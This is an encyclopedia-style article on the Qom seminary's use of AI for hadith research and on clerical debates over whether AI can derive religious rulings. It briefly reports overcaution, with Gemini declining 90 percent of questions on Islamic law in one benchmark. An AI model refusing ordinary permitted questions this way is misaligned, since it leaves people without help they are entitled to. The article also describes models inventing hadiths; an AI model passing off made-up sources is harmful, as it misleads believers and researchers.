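# The Qom seminary and Iran's clerical debates on artificial intelligence

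## The Qom seminary and its work on artificial intelligence

The Qom seminary is the largest Shia seminary in Iran and one of the main centres of Shia learning in the world. A Shia seminary, or *hawza*, is a system of schools, teachers and offices. Qom has had Shia teachers since the eighth century, and Abdolkarim Haeri Yazdi founded the present institution in 1922. It teaches more than 40,000 students, and Sankaran (2023), in *Iranian officials mulling over use of AI to issue fatwas*, put the country's Shia clergy at over 200,000, nearly half of them in Qom. The seminary's scholars have taken up artificial intelligence both as a tool for studying religious texts and as a new subject of religious law.

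### Jurists, followers and the state

The seminary's central discipline is fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, which works out what religious law requires. Shia jurists draw on the Quran, hadith (reports of what the Prophet and the Imams, his successors in Shia belief, said and did), consensus and reason. Ijtihad is the reasoning that leads from these sources to a ruling, and a mujtahid is a jurist qualified to do it. In outline, the mujtahid gathers the verses and hadiths that bear on a question, checks the chain of people who transmitted each hadith, settles what the words meant, and reconciles conflicting reports. The mujtahid's stated opinion is a fatwa. Students learn the method at the highest level of teaching, dars-e kharij, where a jurist argues through open questions in front of the class.

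Lay believers instead practise taqlid, which means following the rulings of a marja, a senior mujtahid of their choice, on matters from prayer to banking. Several maraji are active at any time, and they can disagree. The follower needs a ruling to have hujjiyya, the authority that makes it valid to act on before God. Whether a machine's output could have that authority is a separate dispute.

The seminary is tied to the state through its management. Iran's constitution places a jurist, the supreme leader, above the elected branches of government. In 1980 the first supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, ordered the creation of a management council for the seminary, in coordination with other maraji. The council appoints the director of the Qom seminary, and most seminaries in Iran follow its policies.

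As of December 2026 the supreme leader is Mojtaba Khamenei. According to Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, he took office a week after the strike that killed his father, Ali Khamenei, at the end of February. On 18 November the state broadcaster Press TV carried his tribute to the late marja Vahid Khorasani, one of Qom's most senior teachers, in *Leader hails deceased Grand Ayatollah Vahid Khorasani as pillar of seminary education* (2026). Mojtaba Khamenei's own rank as a scholar is disputed. In *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei's Religious Credentials*, published on the website of an exiled opposition group, Oghbai (2026) argued that the clerical establishment was still trying to secure that rank for him. The director of Iran's seminaries is Alireza Arafi. The state channel's report *آية الله اعرافي* (Al-Alam,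 2026) identified him as director on 21 September, when he was mourning another marja, Musa Shubairi Zanjani.

### The bodies that do the work

The Computer Research Center of Islamic Sciences, usually called Noor, has the longest record. It opened in Qom in 1989, at Ali Khamenei's suggestion, to digitise the texts of the Islamic sciences. It is a public body with branches in Tehran, Isfahan and Mashhad, and the cleric Hossein Bahrami headed it in September 2025. Outside sources describe its link to the seminary slightly differently. Asharq Al-Awsat's *FT: Iran Looks to Harness AI to Issue Fatwas*, a summary of a 2023 *Financial Times* report, calls Noor the city's leading AI research centre and an affiliate of the seminary, with access to its old manuscripts. Pimentel's *Chat GPMufti*, a short comparison of AI fatwa projects in three countries, describes Noor and the seminary as partners.

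Mostafa Alimoradi, a researcher at Noor, recounts the history of the centre's interest in AI in *کارکردهای هوش مصنوعی در پژوهش‌های حدیثی* ("Functions of AI in hadith research"), an article written for Noor's own journal after August 2024. In 1997 the centre held a meeting on whether AI could be useful in the seminary's disciplines, and invited Iranian AI specialists such as Caro Lucas. In 2010 it set up a text-mining group, which brought together scattered projects in similarity search, classification, machine translation, and image and speech processing. A laboratory for AI and digital Islamic and human sciences followed in 2021, and its brief includes publishing datasets and services for outside universities. The division of labour has remained largely the same, with specialists in hadith or fiqh writing down the rules of a problem and programmers building a tool on those rules.

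Noor runs Noormags, a database of journals, and a Quran site with 30 translations and around 1,000 works of commentary. Bahrami said that in 2025 it released a tool for "conversation with hadiths" and used AI to produce 170,000 Persian articles on Islamic history for its history site. It was also translating Noormags articles into Arabic and English, starting with seminary journals. Bahrami did not say who, if anyone, had checked the 170,000 articles.

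Asharq Al-Awsat describes Mohammad Ghotbi's organisation as a state-linked body in Qom that encourages the growth of technology businesses, so it works with companies more than with texts. The public description of its funding gives no detail beyond "state-linked". Ghotbi is known abroad mainly for one remark about fatwas, examined at the end of this section.

The seminary also has its own Steering Committee on Intelligent Technologies, which deals with the technology, and a Contemporary Fiqh Office, which deals with the jurisprudence of new questions. Arafi said in September 2025 that a "document on the seminary, AI and advanced technologies" was close to final and would be the seminary's road map. He divided the work into three parts: theory (philosophy, ethics and law as they bear on AI), the use of AI in the seminary's research, and changes to its teaching and administration. The Institute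 for Islamic Culture and Thought, a research institute, is listed as a partner in the conference Noor planned for October 2025.

### From a digitised book to a search result

Noor's hadith software is the clearest practical example of this work. The centre presented the fourth version of *Jami al-Ahadith* ("Collector of Hadiths") in Qom on 8 September 2025, and its journal, *Rahavard-e Noor*, published the speeches as *دیجیتال‌سازی منابع حدیثی* (2025) ("Digitising hadith sources"). The figures below are therefore Noor's own, and most come from Bashtani, the cleric who heads its hadith group.

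The seminary's work on artificial intelligence begins with digitised books. Noor started digitising in the late 1980s with the Four Books, the basic hadith collections of Twelver Shiism. Version 4 of its collection contains 742 titles in 1,655 volumes, up from about 470 titles in the previous version. The staff also added full vowel signs to the Arabic text of the hadiths. Many printed editions lack these signs, which often determine how a word should be read.

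Noor next extracted some 434,000 hadiths from 245 collections. It gave each one a unique identifier and its own file, which records the book, volume, page and chapter it came from. The software can therefore link any two hadiths, regardless of where they were printed.

Many of the 434,000 are repeats, because compilers copied from one another for a thousand years. The software groups identical texts, which leaves about 170,000 distinct ones. Researchers can now read a text once, with its variants to hand, instead of rereading it in several books. The software also links commentary across books. If a hadith stands without comment in *al-Kafi*, the most respected of the Four Books, but a later author explained the same text in the encyclopaedic *Bihar al-Anwar*, that explanation appears beside the *al-Kafi* entry.

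The software then runs a looser comparison to find related texts. It treats two hadiths that share more than 80 percent of their wording as the same text, and a short hadith whose words all occur in a longer one as part of the longer one. It also marks hadiths that a later collection took from an earlier one. Noor says these links are more than 95 percent accurate and concedes small errors, though Bashtani did not say how the centre had measured this. Even with one link per hadith, a 5 percent error rate would mean more than 21,000 wrong links.

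Noor then adds any other material it has to each file. About 292,000 hadiths have a Persian translation, nearly 200,000 have a commentary, and about 220,000 have data on their chain of transmission. The transmission data matter most to jurists, who usually judge a report's reliability by its chain, but only about half the hadiths in the collection have them.

The new online semantic search looks for texts close in meaning to the query, whereas an ordinary search finds the words typed in. Bashtani's example was a search for "the importance of thinking", which brings up a famous hadith that the best worship is thought, along with dozens of related reports. Researchers can filter the results by book, the century in which the author died, the author's school, or the speaker. They can also open a graph of the texts connected with a hadith, compare two versions, and export a selection to a word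 processor.

Bahrami's example of a finished result concerned *Da'a'im al-Islam*, a law book by a tenth-century Ismaili jurist. Twelver scholars have long debated how far to rely on it. Using the software, a researcher can quickly find that about 49 percent of the book's hadiths also occur in the Four Books, whole, shortened or slightly reworded. Adding the later compilations raises the share to 81 percent, and adding the nineteenth-century *Mustadrak al-Wasa'il* leaves only one or two percent without a match.

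Such a count would once have taken months, but its results need careful interpretation. The compilers of *Bihar al-Anwar* and the *Mustadrak* quoted *Da'a'im* itself, so a match in those works may only be a report copied from it. The 49 percent is much better evidence of independent support, though the chains of transmission still need checking. Another of Noor's figures is a rough test of the matching. The software finds nearly all of *al-Kafi* (97 percent) in *al-Wafi*, as one would expect of a seventeenth-century work whose author set out to combine the Four Books, which include *al-Kafi*.

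The software, then, finds, sorts and compares. Alimoradi sets about the same limit. He thinks AI is useful for labelling hadiths by subject, extracting keywords, finding parallel or conflicting reports, mapping the links between narrators and drafting translations for a person to correct. In his view, it could not yet carry out a whole piece of research without supervision, because classical Arabic differs from the modern language on which most models are trained, near-synonyms such as *ra'y* (opinion) and *zann* (conjecture) carry distinct meanings in hadith, and good databases covering both Shia and Sunni collections were scarce.

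His gravest warning is that some common language models make up hadiths and attribute them to the Prophet or the Imams with very exact citations, and that a careless researcher may pass them on. This fault is especially serious in a tradition that has spent centuries weeding out forged reports. His article reviews other people's work and does not test any model, and the models have improved greatly since he wrote it. Some of his optimistic claims are also untested, such as the claim that ChatGPT can judge a chain of narrators if it has the data.

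A search over a fixed collection avoids the problem because every result is a record with a page number. Bahrami placed Noor's "conversation with hadiths", by contrast, in a coming generation of tools that analyse and generate text as well as retrieve it. The researcher puts a new idea to the tool and receives an answer drawn from hadith. Bahrami published no error rate. If the tool composes its own sentences, the user has to check each one against the file it cites.

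Bahrami said another obstacle was that many teachers and researchers did not know what the software could do. Even specialists had missed some of its main functions, so Noor was making training videos.

### Meetings and courses

Qom held its first AI conference in 2020, according to Sankaran. Seminary teachers devoted an assembly to the subject in December 2024. There are now dars-e kharij courses on AI, which means jurists treat it as an open question worth debating at the highest level. At the launch in September 2025, Arafi mentioned a seminary association for cyberspace and AI, and degree subjects in the field that had already admitted several intakes of students. He also praised the scholar Mofidi for years of work on a multi-volume *Fiqh of AI*.

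The most ambitious plan was Noor's first national conference on digital Islamic and human sciences. Akbar Rashedinia described it in an interview with Noor's journal, *پیشگامی در علوم اسلامی و انسانی دیجیتال* (2025) ("Leading the way in digital Islamic and human sciences"). He heads a research institute that Noor founded in the Iranian year 1403 (March 2024 to March 2025) under a licence from the seminaries' supreme council. The conference was scheduled for 9 October 2025, a date Bahrami repeated in September. Both men spoke before the event, so their statements can confirm that it was planned and prepared for, but not that it took place.

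In preparation, Noor wrote to almost a hundred institutions, and about fifty joined, among them the Qom seminary, the University of Tehran and Amirkabir University. By the time of the interview, three preliminary meetings had taken place or were under way, a fourth was planned for Mashhad, and more than 100 papers had arrived. The programme had four themes: the theory of the new field, its benefits, AI in particular, and surveys of existing research.

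Rashedinia justified the programme by pointing to Western universities, which he said had worked on digital humanities for over fifty years and on digital Islamic studies for more than ten. If Iran stayed out, he said, its scholars would end up commenting on other people's findings about their own texts. He compared this to Iran's traditional medicine, which he said lost its place because its practitioners did not adopt new instruments, though that explanation is generous to traditional medicine. He also gave a good example of what the new methods can find. Western researchers compared three transmitted versions of the *Muwatta*, an early law book by Malik ibn Anas, and estimated how many of the differences came from miscopying and how many from mishearing. Rashedinia said hadith scholars had always looked for copying errors but had not discussed errors of hearing.

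### Five hours instead of fifty days

Most people outside Iran who have heard of AI in Qom learned of it through a *Financial Times* report of September 2023. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's account of that report, Ghotbi said that robots could not replace senior clerics but could serve them as "a trusted assistant", helping them issue a fatwa in five hours instead of the current 50 days. He added that the clergy should not oppose Iranians' wish to share in technical progress. In July 2023, Arafi had said that the seminary must get involved with AI.

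Ghotbi gave no test results to support the figures, and it is unclear what the 50 days measure. Most questions from lay believers need no new research, because the marja's office can answer them from existing rulings. The long cases must be the new and difficult ones, and some of the 50 days may be time a question spends waiting. On the generous assumption that they are 50 eight-hour working days, or 400 hours, the assistant would have to remove almost 99 percent of the work to reduce the total to five hours. Finding and comparing texts would have to be nearly the whole job, leaving five hours for the jurist to weigh the chains of transmission, reconcile conflicting reports and decide.

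Noor's software supports the modest part of Ghotbi's claim, that a machine can assist. It is a working system that speeds up the gathering of texts, perhaps by a great deal. Bahrami described the gain in speed and precision as almost impossible to achieve by hand, but he did not time anyone, and *Jami al-Ahadith* does far less than produce a fatwa. To test the number, researchers would need to have comparable jurists work through the same sort of question with and without the tool, count the hours and compare the rulings.

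Sankaran reported that the Qom trials were still at an early stage in 2023. Egypt had announced its own AI-assisted fatwa system in January 2020. Dubai had gone further in 2019, when its Islamic affairs department set up a programme called Virtual Ifta (*ifta* is the giving of fatwas). Pimentel writes that the government ended it within two years, as it turned its attention to business uses of AI.

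## Whether a machine can derive religious rulings

Noor's software finds and compares texts, and the jurist makes the ruling. Scholars in Qom and abroad have since asked whether a machine could also derive rulings, and whether a believer could act on them. The two questions may have different answers, because a system might reason well about Islamic law and still lack the authority that taqlid requires.

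### Old answers and new questions

Zahra Takhshid's *ChatGPT and the Marjaʿ* (2025) illustrates a routine question with a scene from the Iranian film *A Separation*, in which a caregiver telephones her marja's office about a religious problem in her job. Believers can now search for existing rulings on the marja's website or look in the *risala*, the manual of rulings that a marja publishes. A language model that answers the caregiver's question works as a search tool. The marja keeps the authority, and the model only has to report the ruling correctly.

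A model that only reports existing rulings can still go wrong, because maraji disagree and it has to report the ruling of the one the user follows. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, warns that chatbots tend to merge legitimate disagreements into one fluent answer, and may blend Sunni and Shia law without telling the user. An answer that blended the rulings of several maraji would not be the ruling of any of them, so a follower would have no clear ground for acting on it. Ahmad's survey includes one chatbot made for Shia users, WisQu, which draws on the Quran, hadith and Shia fiqh.

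The department behind Dubai's Virtual Ifta promoted it as the world's first AI fatwa service, but it retrieved rulings and did not derive them. According to Hasan Latifi (2024), in *Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in the Process of Shi'i Ijtihad*, it matched a user's question to similar ones in a stock of existing fatwas and displayed the stored answer. Latifi blames public distrust for the service's failure, whereas Pimentel pointed to the government's turn towards business uses of AI. Latifi cites a survey by Sofia Tsourlaki in which 96.3 percent of respondents said they would not trust a computer's fatwa. The respondents were English-speaking Sunni users of Facebook, so the figure is weak evidence about Shia believers in Iran.

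Ijtihad in the full sense begins with questions that have no stored answer. One of Takhshid's examples is how an astronaut should perform the five daily prayers.

### Ijtihad in three steps

Takhshid divides the work into three stages: studying the sources, deriving a ruling by the principles of interpretation, and fitting the ruling to present circumstances. She takes the scheme from Ruhollah Shamsi Koushki, a researcher in fiqh and politics, and thinks a language model could in principle do all three. Shamsi Koushki's 2021 Persian article on the uses of AI in ijtihad lists what a machine might do at each stage.

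Studying the sources requires the broadest knowledge. Latifi counts more than twelve disciplines in the whole process. The jurist checks the hadiths and their narrators, and reads what other jurists have concluded over some 1,200 years. Commentaries, dictionaries and grammar help the jurist decide whether a verse lays down a law or only gives moral advice. Shamsi Koushki would have AI group hadiths into families, separate reports that preserve the speaker's words from those that give only the meaning, and trace how opinion on a question developed. He also suggests using biographers' verdicts to rate each narrator's reliability as a percentage. But later biographers often relied on earlier ones, so a simple count could include the same judgement several times.

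The usual objection at this stage is that models invent sources. Latifi adds that only someone with a mujtahid's training could reliably catch the inventions, and that even an expert would have to check the texts. Mahdi Shabzendedar and Mahmoud Rajabi, two of the clerics he cites, worried that researchers would lose touch with the sources and become worse at deduction, though both still favoured using AI.

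Shamsi Koushki thinks that, in deriving a ruling, AI could search widely for clues to a word's meaning, find reasons to prefer one report over another, and work through a question using the method of a chosen school or jurist. Takhshid sees another similarity between jurists and AI models in the uncertainty of their answers, since a mujtahid often reaches only *zann*, a well-founded opinion that may be wrong.

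A model's answer may be probable without being a kind of conjecture that Shia jurists accept. Latifi explains that these jurists do not accept personal opinion as a source of law. Where the texts are silent, they rely on "valid conjectures", and they argue at length about which conjectures are valid.

Latifi also objects that generative models change their answers. He asked HadithGPT, a chatbot trained on about 40,000 Sunni hadiths, which wife the Prophet loved most, and received different names on different tries. Jurists change their rulings too, but they do so after finding new evidence or rethinking the old, whereas HadithGPT's answers changed when nothing in the system had. Engineers can suppress most of this variation with a setting, but receiving the same name every time would give the user no better reason to believe it.

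Shamsi Koushki uses the sale of blood as an example of fitting a ruling to circumstances. A text forbids it, but jurists now permit it because they think blood was banned only because it had no worthwhile use at the time. He thinks AI could follow such changes in use and custom, which many mujtahids neglect because they are complicated. AI might also make expert opinion more precise. A doctor may know only that fasting harms a patient, while a system with the right data might identify the days on which it does. Jurists already consult outsiders on questions of fact like these.

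Latifi describes a harder case, in which a believer is obsessive about a religious duty. A mujtahid who knows the believer may forbid them an act that is obligatory for everyone else, because the standard ruling could worsen the obsession. This decision depends on personal knowledge of the believer, which no collection of texts supplies.

### GPT-4 on the hijab

Latifi's article, published in April 2024, describes an early trial of a language model on a contested question in Iran. A woman's death in September 2022 had set off long unrest there and a debate about whether Islamic law makes the hijab compulsory. Latifi asked GPT-4 how a jurist would reach a ruling on the hijab from the Islamic sources. According to its answer, the evidence for the hijab is substantial and nobody can readily disregard it. To determine whether it is permissible, the answer continued, one could only present the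 various interpretations of the relevant Quranic verses.

This covers little more than part of the study of the sources. In Latifi's account, GPT-4 pointed to the verses but gave no hadiths, chains of transmission or opinions of earlier jurists. It offered no principle for choosing among the interpretations and reached no ruling. Iranians were arguing about both what religious law requires a woman to wear and whether an Islamic government has to enforce it, but GPT-4 did not separate the two questions.

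Latifi was still impressed by the breadth of knowledge in a model not specially trained on Islamic sources, but less impressed by its Sunni slant. When he asked what ijtihad means in Shia Islam, ChatGPT replied that the meaning was similar to the Sunni one, which missed the Shia rejection of personal opinion. He concluded that generative models were not yet suitable for ijtihad but might become so. His trial consisted of a few conversations with a model that has long been out of date.

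### Who holds what

The most hopeful statement from Qom came in November 2024 from the head of the seminary's association for the principles of jurisprudence, whom Takhshid quotes without naming. He said AI could not yet derive rulings but "may soon achieve that ability". He left open whether it would meet the conditions for a mujtahid. He also called its error rate relatively low but gave no figure.

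Naser Makarem Shirazi, one of Qom's senior maraji, was more guarded. Takhshid summarises a statement Makarem Shirazi prepared for a conference on AI and fiqh in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. He held that fiqh differs from other fields in its use of AI because believers received religious knowledge through the Prophet's family. He wanted scholars to use modern technology in studying the sources, but rigorously and with regard for the special nature of that knowledge. Improvements in AI do not weaken this argument, because it concerns where the knowledge came from. But the argument is incomplete, since today's jurists also know the Imams' teaching through texts, which a machine can read too.

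Other writers in Qom treat AI mainly as a way to save time. Two specialists in fiqh and a computer engineer at the University of Qom took this approach in *امکان سنجی قابلیت های هوش مصنوعی در تسریع فرایند استنباط احکام شرعی* ("The feasibility of using AI to speed up the derivation of religious rulings", 2024).

The cleric Abdul Hamid Vasiti, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Islamic Sciences*, expects specialised chatbots to compete as brands in each branch of Islamic learning, and researchers to give some brands' answers more weight than others'. His example of a trusted brand is a chatbot from the Research Institute for Islamic Culture and Thought, where he works. He writes about credibility in research and does not discuss ijtihad, and a chatbot could earn that credibility without having hujjiyya.

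Abolqasem Alidoust raised AI in a dars-e kharij lecture on the qualifications of a judge as early as December 2019, according to Takhshid's references. The setting is apt because in fiqh both a judge and a marja must meet conditions of character as well as learning.

Latifi considers the same issue through the *ijaza*, a senior jurist's written permission certifying that a student can perform ijtihad. The jurist grants it after coming to trust the student, usually over years of lectures and debate, and there is no fixed examination. Latifi therefore thinks it may not be impossible for an AI to earn one, unless a mujtahid has to be human, a question he leaves to others. Takhshid accepts that a model might one day perform ijtihad but highly doubts that one could replace the marja.

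### Hujjiyya and the dead marja

The head of the Qom association, whom Takhshid quotes, considered the argument that if AI merely locates the correct ruling, whoever follows that ruling is following religious law. However, lay believers cannot tell when the ruling is correct.

Hujjiyya deals with this uncertainty. In Shia legal theory, a ruling that has hujjiyya binds the believer if it is right and excuses the believer before God if it is wrong. Someone who followed a qualified marja into an error therefore has an excuse, but someone who followed a chatbot into the same error would have to show that relying on it was legitimate, and a high accuracy score does not settle that. The burden of proof also falls on the chatbot's defenders, because jurists treat a source of doubtful authority as having none. Despite his enthusiasm, Shamsi Koushki makes the use of AI in deriving rulings conditional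 on proof that its results have hujjiyya.

Many jurists forbid believers to start following a marja who has died, however learned he was. Takhshid asks whether relying on a language model is comparable. The comparison suggests an objection to relying on one, because if a great scholar loses this authority when he dies, a system that is not sentient can hardly have it.

The objection has some force. A scholar's books don't become less accurate when he dies, so the bar on choosing a dead marja must rest on something other than accuracy. But many of the same jurists allow believers to keep following a marja they chose while he was alive, so a ruling can keep its authority without a living mind behind it. The bar also applies only to lay followers choosing a marja, and living jurists use the books of dead ones every day.

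This is compatible with the association head's other suggestion, that jurists could use AI as they use the study of hadith narrators. Jurists rely on biographers who died many centuries ago to decide whether a narrator was trustworthy, but they still make the ruling themselves. The comparison is a good defence of AI as a jurist's assistant, though it does not justify a lay believer consulting a chatbot alone.

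It is weak at explaining its results. A jurist using a biographical dictionary can see who vouched for a narrator and disagree. Latifi considers opacity the most important problem for an AI assistant, because a supervising jurist can correct bias and fabrication but cannot assess a conclusion whose grounds are hidden. A mujtahid who accepted such a conclusion without examining it would come close to practising taqlid towards a machine. Noor's search also largely avoids this problem, because it draws no legal conclusions.

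### The tobacco fatwa

A marja is also a leader, which Takhshid illustrates with a famous fatwa. Iran's Qajar rulers had granted a British citizen a fifty-year monopoly on buying, selling and manufacturing the country's tobacco. In 1891 the marja Mirza Shirazi called for a boycott of all tobacco. So many Iranians obeyed that the shah cancelled the monopoly.

Takhshid argues that ChatGPT would probably not have forbidden tobacco if it had existed at the time, because the fatwa depended on understanding the political situation. She was writing in April 2025 about models that relied on old training data and could at best look up public information. This part of her argument is now dated, since a model that knew the terms of the concession might well propose a boycott. Shamsi Koushki had already included finding circumstances that change the ruling on something in a list of tasks for AI.

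Her stronger point is that believers obey a marja whom they have come to trust, so she doubts that anyone would have cared to follow the same words from a machine. Latifi gives a modern parallel, Ali al-Sistani's call to fight the Islamic State group. Thousands of Iraqi Shia answered it, and many died. He asks who would be responsible if a machine issued such a call by mistake. Ahmad expects responsibility to spread among developers, institutions and the people who select the data, with no clear way for the believer to appeal.

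### What the tests show

Some of these objections concern faults that developers can fix, such as invented hadiths, a Sunni slant, unstable answers and ignorance of recent events. Others would remain even if a model never made a mistake. It has no hujjiyya, it cannot answer for its rulings before God, and believers have not given it their trust. Only jurists and their followers could change that. To address opacity, engineers can make a system show its grounds, but jurists have to decide how much explanation is enough.

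Tests can measure only the faults, and few of them cover Shia law. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (Shamsfard, Saaberi and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,000 questions in Persian, 100 of them on religion, with an emphasis on Shia law and belief. Llama3-70B, a general model, gave fully correct answers to 54 percent of the religious questions. Dorna and PersianMind, two models adapted to Persian, scored 39 and 29 percent. With so few questions, chance alone could move each score by nine or ten points, and all three models are now old. A side experiment on 100 questions from the wider collection is more relevant to ijtihad. In 43 percent of cases, the model could not fully justify a correct choice.

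*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of legal knowledge, tests nine models on 718 questions based on 38 books from seven schools of law. Four of the books, including *al-Kafi* and Khomeini's *Tahrir al-Wasila*, belong to the Jafari school, which Twelver Shiites follow. The main results pool all seven schools, so they don't separately measure the models' performance on Jafari law. Another AI model graded the answers, and two experts in Islamic law independently graded a sample of 140.

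GPT-5 came first, with 67.65 percent correct and 21.25 percent containing false or invented material. That is hard to reconcile with the "relatively low" error rate the association head had described about a year before these models were tested. The ranking at the top means little, however, because the overall score is a plain average of 13 tasks, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. One more correct answer on a five-question task raises a model's total by about 1.5 points, and GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only two points.

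GPT-5 scored 78 percent when it had to explain the reason behind a rule, but 47 percent when it had to list the exact conditions that a book sets. A jurist needs both, and a fluent explanation can hide a mistake in the conditions. The team also asked 51 questions with false premises, such as how al-Allama al-Hilli arranged the hadiths in *al-Kafi*, a book by Kulayni. With sample answers to guide them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the false premises, while the weakest model accepted 44.

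These were closed-book examinations, whereas jurists work with a library. Models that can search the texts should do better, though Elmahjub and colleagues note that American legal research tools that search legal texts still gave false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. The answer key also comes from existing books, so the test measures knowledge of settled law more than the ability to derive new law. Twelve of the questions call for *qiyas*, or legal analogy, which Twelver jurists generally reject as a source of rulings.

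Other tests are less informative about Shia law. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) covered only the four main Sunni schools. The best model it tested, GPT-4o, answered 46 percent of questions on worship correctly in English and 28 percent in Arabic, according to Elmahjub and colleagues' summary. Gemini declined to answer 90 percent of the time and was wrong in only 1 percent of cases, so it was safer for believers but seldom useful.

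Newer scores are much higher. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Quran, hadith and fiqh. Average scores ranged from 39.8 percent to 93.8 percent, with Gemini 3 Flash the highest. *Jais 2* (2026) reported that an Arabic-centred model scored 80.71 percent on general Islamic knowledge. Neither figure is a score for Jafari law, and multiple choice is easier than composing an answer. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) is designed to be more demanding, adding open questions and passages for comment to multiple choice and drawing on 35 classical works in seven fields. Latifi proposed in 2024 to train a model on the full range of sources used in Shia ijtihad and then study its answers in detail, which would address the dispute in Qom more directly.

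*Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (Abdelwahab, 2026) describes a system that converts fully vowelled classical Arabic into logical rules and deduces rulings from them, without a language model at its core. The work continues Abdelwahab's research from 2016 and did not come out of the Qom debate. It treats analogy as an ordinary part of legal reasoning, as Sunni jurists do. Such a system would meet Latifi's complaint about hidden reasoning, because a jurist could inspect every step from rule to ruling, but someone would still have to decide which hadiths to accept before entering any rules.

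## What clerics think AI is and how they say it may be used

Which uses of AI a jurist allows depends partly on what he thinks AI is. Three University of Tehran researchers, Alikhani, Malekmohammadi and Gholami (2025), have made the widest survey of clerical opinion on what AI is. *The engagement of Hawzeh media with Artificial Intelligence as a modern technology* covers 122 texts that seminary outlets published between April 2023 and June 2025: 82 from Hawzah News Agency, 33 from the weekly *Ofogh-e Hawzeh* and seven from the periodical *Pasdar-e Eslam*. The researchers marked the ideas in these texts with about 576 codes, which they grouped into three themes: what AI is, how it relates to power, and what the seminary does with it. The power theme includes claims that AI is a weapon in media warfare and that countries that fall behind in it will be marginalized.

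The study included every item that a search for "artificial intelligence" found in the two print titles. It drew search results at random from the news agency and kept those that fitted its subject, so two-thirds of the sample depended on the researchers' judgement of what was relevant. The study reports no check by a second reader.

The bigger limit is that all three outlets are close to the seminary establishment, and a cleric who thinks the establishment's enthusiasm for AI is a mistake is unlikely to appear in them. The study can show the range of opinion that official media print, but not how common each opinion is in Qom. It also cites headlines more often than speakers, and it counts a report on a librarians' conference in Khorasan as one text, the same as a statement by a senior jurist.

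### Thought without will

In the study, clerics broadly agree that AI has no will in the human sense, but they disagree about its intelligence. Some hold that it thinks and has a kind of rational faculty. Others say it has no real intelligence and is a system of patterns, and the argument that AI deserves less authority than a dead marja comes from this group. At a Qom meeting on the hajj in October 2023, a speaker defined AI as a machine's ability to imitate part or all of human thought and then to produce behaviour, a definition both sides could accept.

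Alikhani and colleagues give little of the reasoning behind either position. A footnote in Mohammadian's *A Reflection on the Interaction Between Medical Jurisprudence and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports Ayatollah Fazel Lankarani's argument for the more generous one. He holds that an ordinary computer works with words, whereas AI recognises meaning, which he says presupposes a hidden perception in every part of the world. He thinks the Quran may allude to this perception where it says that everything glorifies God in a way people do not understand (17:44), though he does not insist on the reading.

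On that reading, the verse also applies to stones and pocket calculators. It might explain how a machine could perceive anything at all, but it does not explain the difference between AI and an ordinary computer, which was Fazel Lankarani's starting point. His practical claim does not depend on the metaphysics. He expects AI to identify connections that a jurist may miss, such as one verse's bearing on ten others.

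Clerics who rate AI highly still place it below revelation. The Quran challenges doubters to produce a chapter like its own (the *tahaddi*), and language models that write fluent Arabic have made that challenge topical again. A speaker in Qom answered in May 2025 that the miracle lies in the book's content and "divine spirit", which AI cannot reach. On this view, matching the Quran's style would not meet the challenge, but it is also harder for an outsider to judge what would. The same report listed creativity, reasoning and understanding emotions as weak points of AI, though reasoning is no longer one.

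### Is AI neutral?

The largest group in the study, by number of codes, treats AI as an instrument that people can control if they use it deliberately. Other writers call this view superficial and blame it on university academics. One says these academics want AI only to solve problems such as taxation and money laundering. The critics also reject the opposite view, that technology has a fixed essence stronger than its users, because they think this belief makes people passive. They favour a mixture of the two views but do not say how it would work. Other clerics think AI's worth depends on the purpose it serves. One wrote in February 2025 that tools made and used with divine intent become "sanctified and blessed".

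The groups overlap more than the study suggests. Alikhani and colleagues quote a call to seize AI's opportunities while watching its threats as an example of the neutral-tool view. But Hawzah News Agency ran that call in February 2024 under the headline "Artificial intelligence technology is certainly directional", which is nearly the opposite view.

To make sense of the disagreements, the researchers turn to Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who argues that a society can reshape technology to carry its own values. They conclude that clerics see AI as fluid. In the clerics' view, present AI comes from the West and has a secular character that can mislead people or subject them to others. Clerics believe that careful preparation can neutralise that character and leave them with a tool, which they can then give an Islamic character through new data and algorithms.

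No single cleric quoted in the study sets out that whole sequence. The researchers pieced it together from people who disagree with one another, and it works best for data. Several clerics define AI by its data and infer that whoever supplies the data can steer the system. In December 2023 the seminary's Steering Committee on Intelligent Technologies complained that much of the available material on Islam was superficial or misleading, and that some came from people hostile to the religion. The committee also admitted that many credible datasets from seminary research centres were not public, so AI tools could not use them. By that account, the seminary could solve part of the problem by publishing those datasets.

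Alikhani and colleagues also noticed clerics starting to describe religion in computing terms. In October 2023, one writer called the Quran a "data-driven" processing of the world's phenomena. The writer proposed that the seminary approach AI through "revelatory intelligence", with everyone from first-year students to mujtahids sharing the work.

### Four earlier views of technology

Most of these positions predate current AI systems. Nasiri, Azkia and Mahdavi (2016), in *Technology and Muslims*, interviewed Qom scholars about modern technology in general, with questions on the internet, satellite television and censorship. They name 22 interviewees, including Makarem Shirazi, Alidoust and Shabzendedar, but do not say who held which view. They built four models from 1,064 pieces of raw data.

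The first model is the closest to legal reasoning. It treats technology like a knife, which can do good or harm, and the jurist classifies each technology by its benefits. Some technologies are permitted, and a few of these become obligatory because the Islamic system needs them to survive, such as weapons for resisting an enemy. Others, such as gambling equipment and the atomic bomb, are forbidden. The rest are dual-use. The texts of religious law do not mention them, and their status depends on how people use them. Supporters of this model want the government to control what enters the country and to censor it where necessary.

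Supporters of the second model also regard technology as a neutral tool, but they trust people to choose. They recall that the Prophet sent men to Yemen to learn military techniques. They call import bans backward and would rather educate users than police them.

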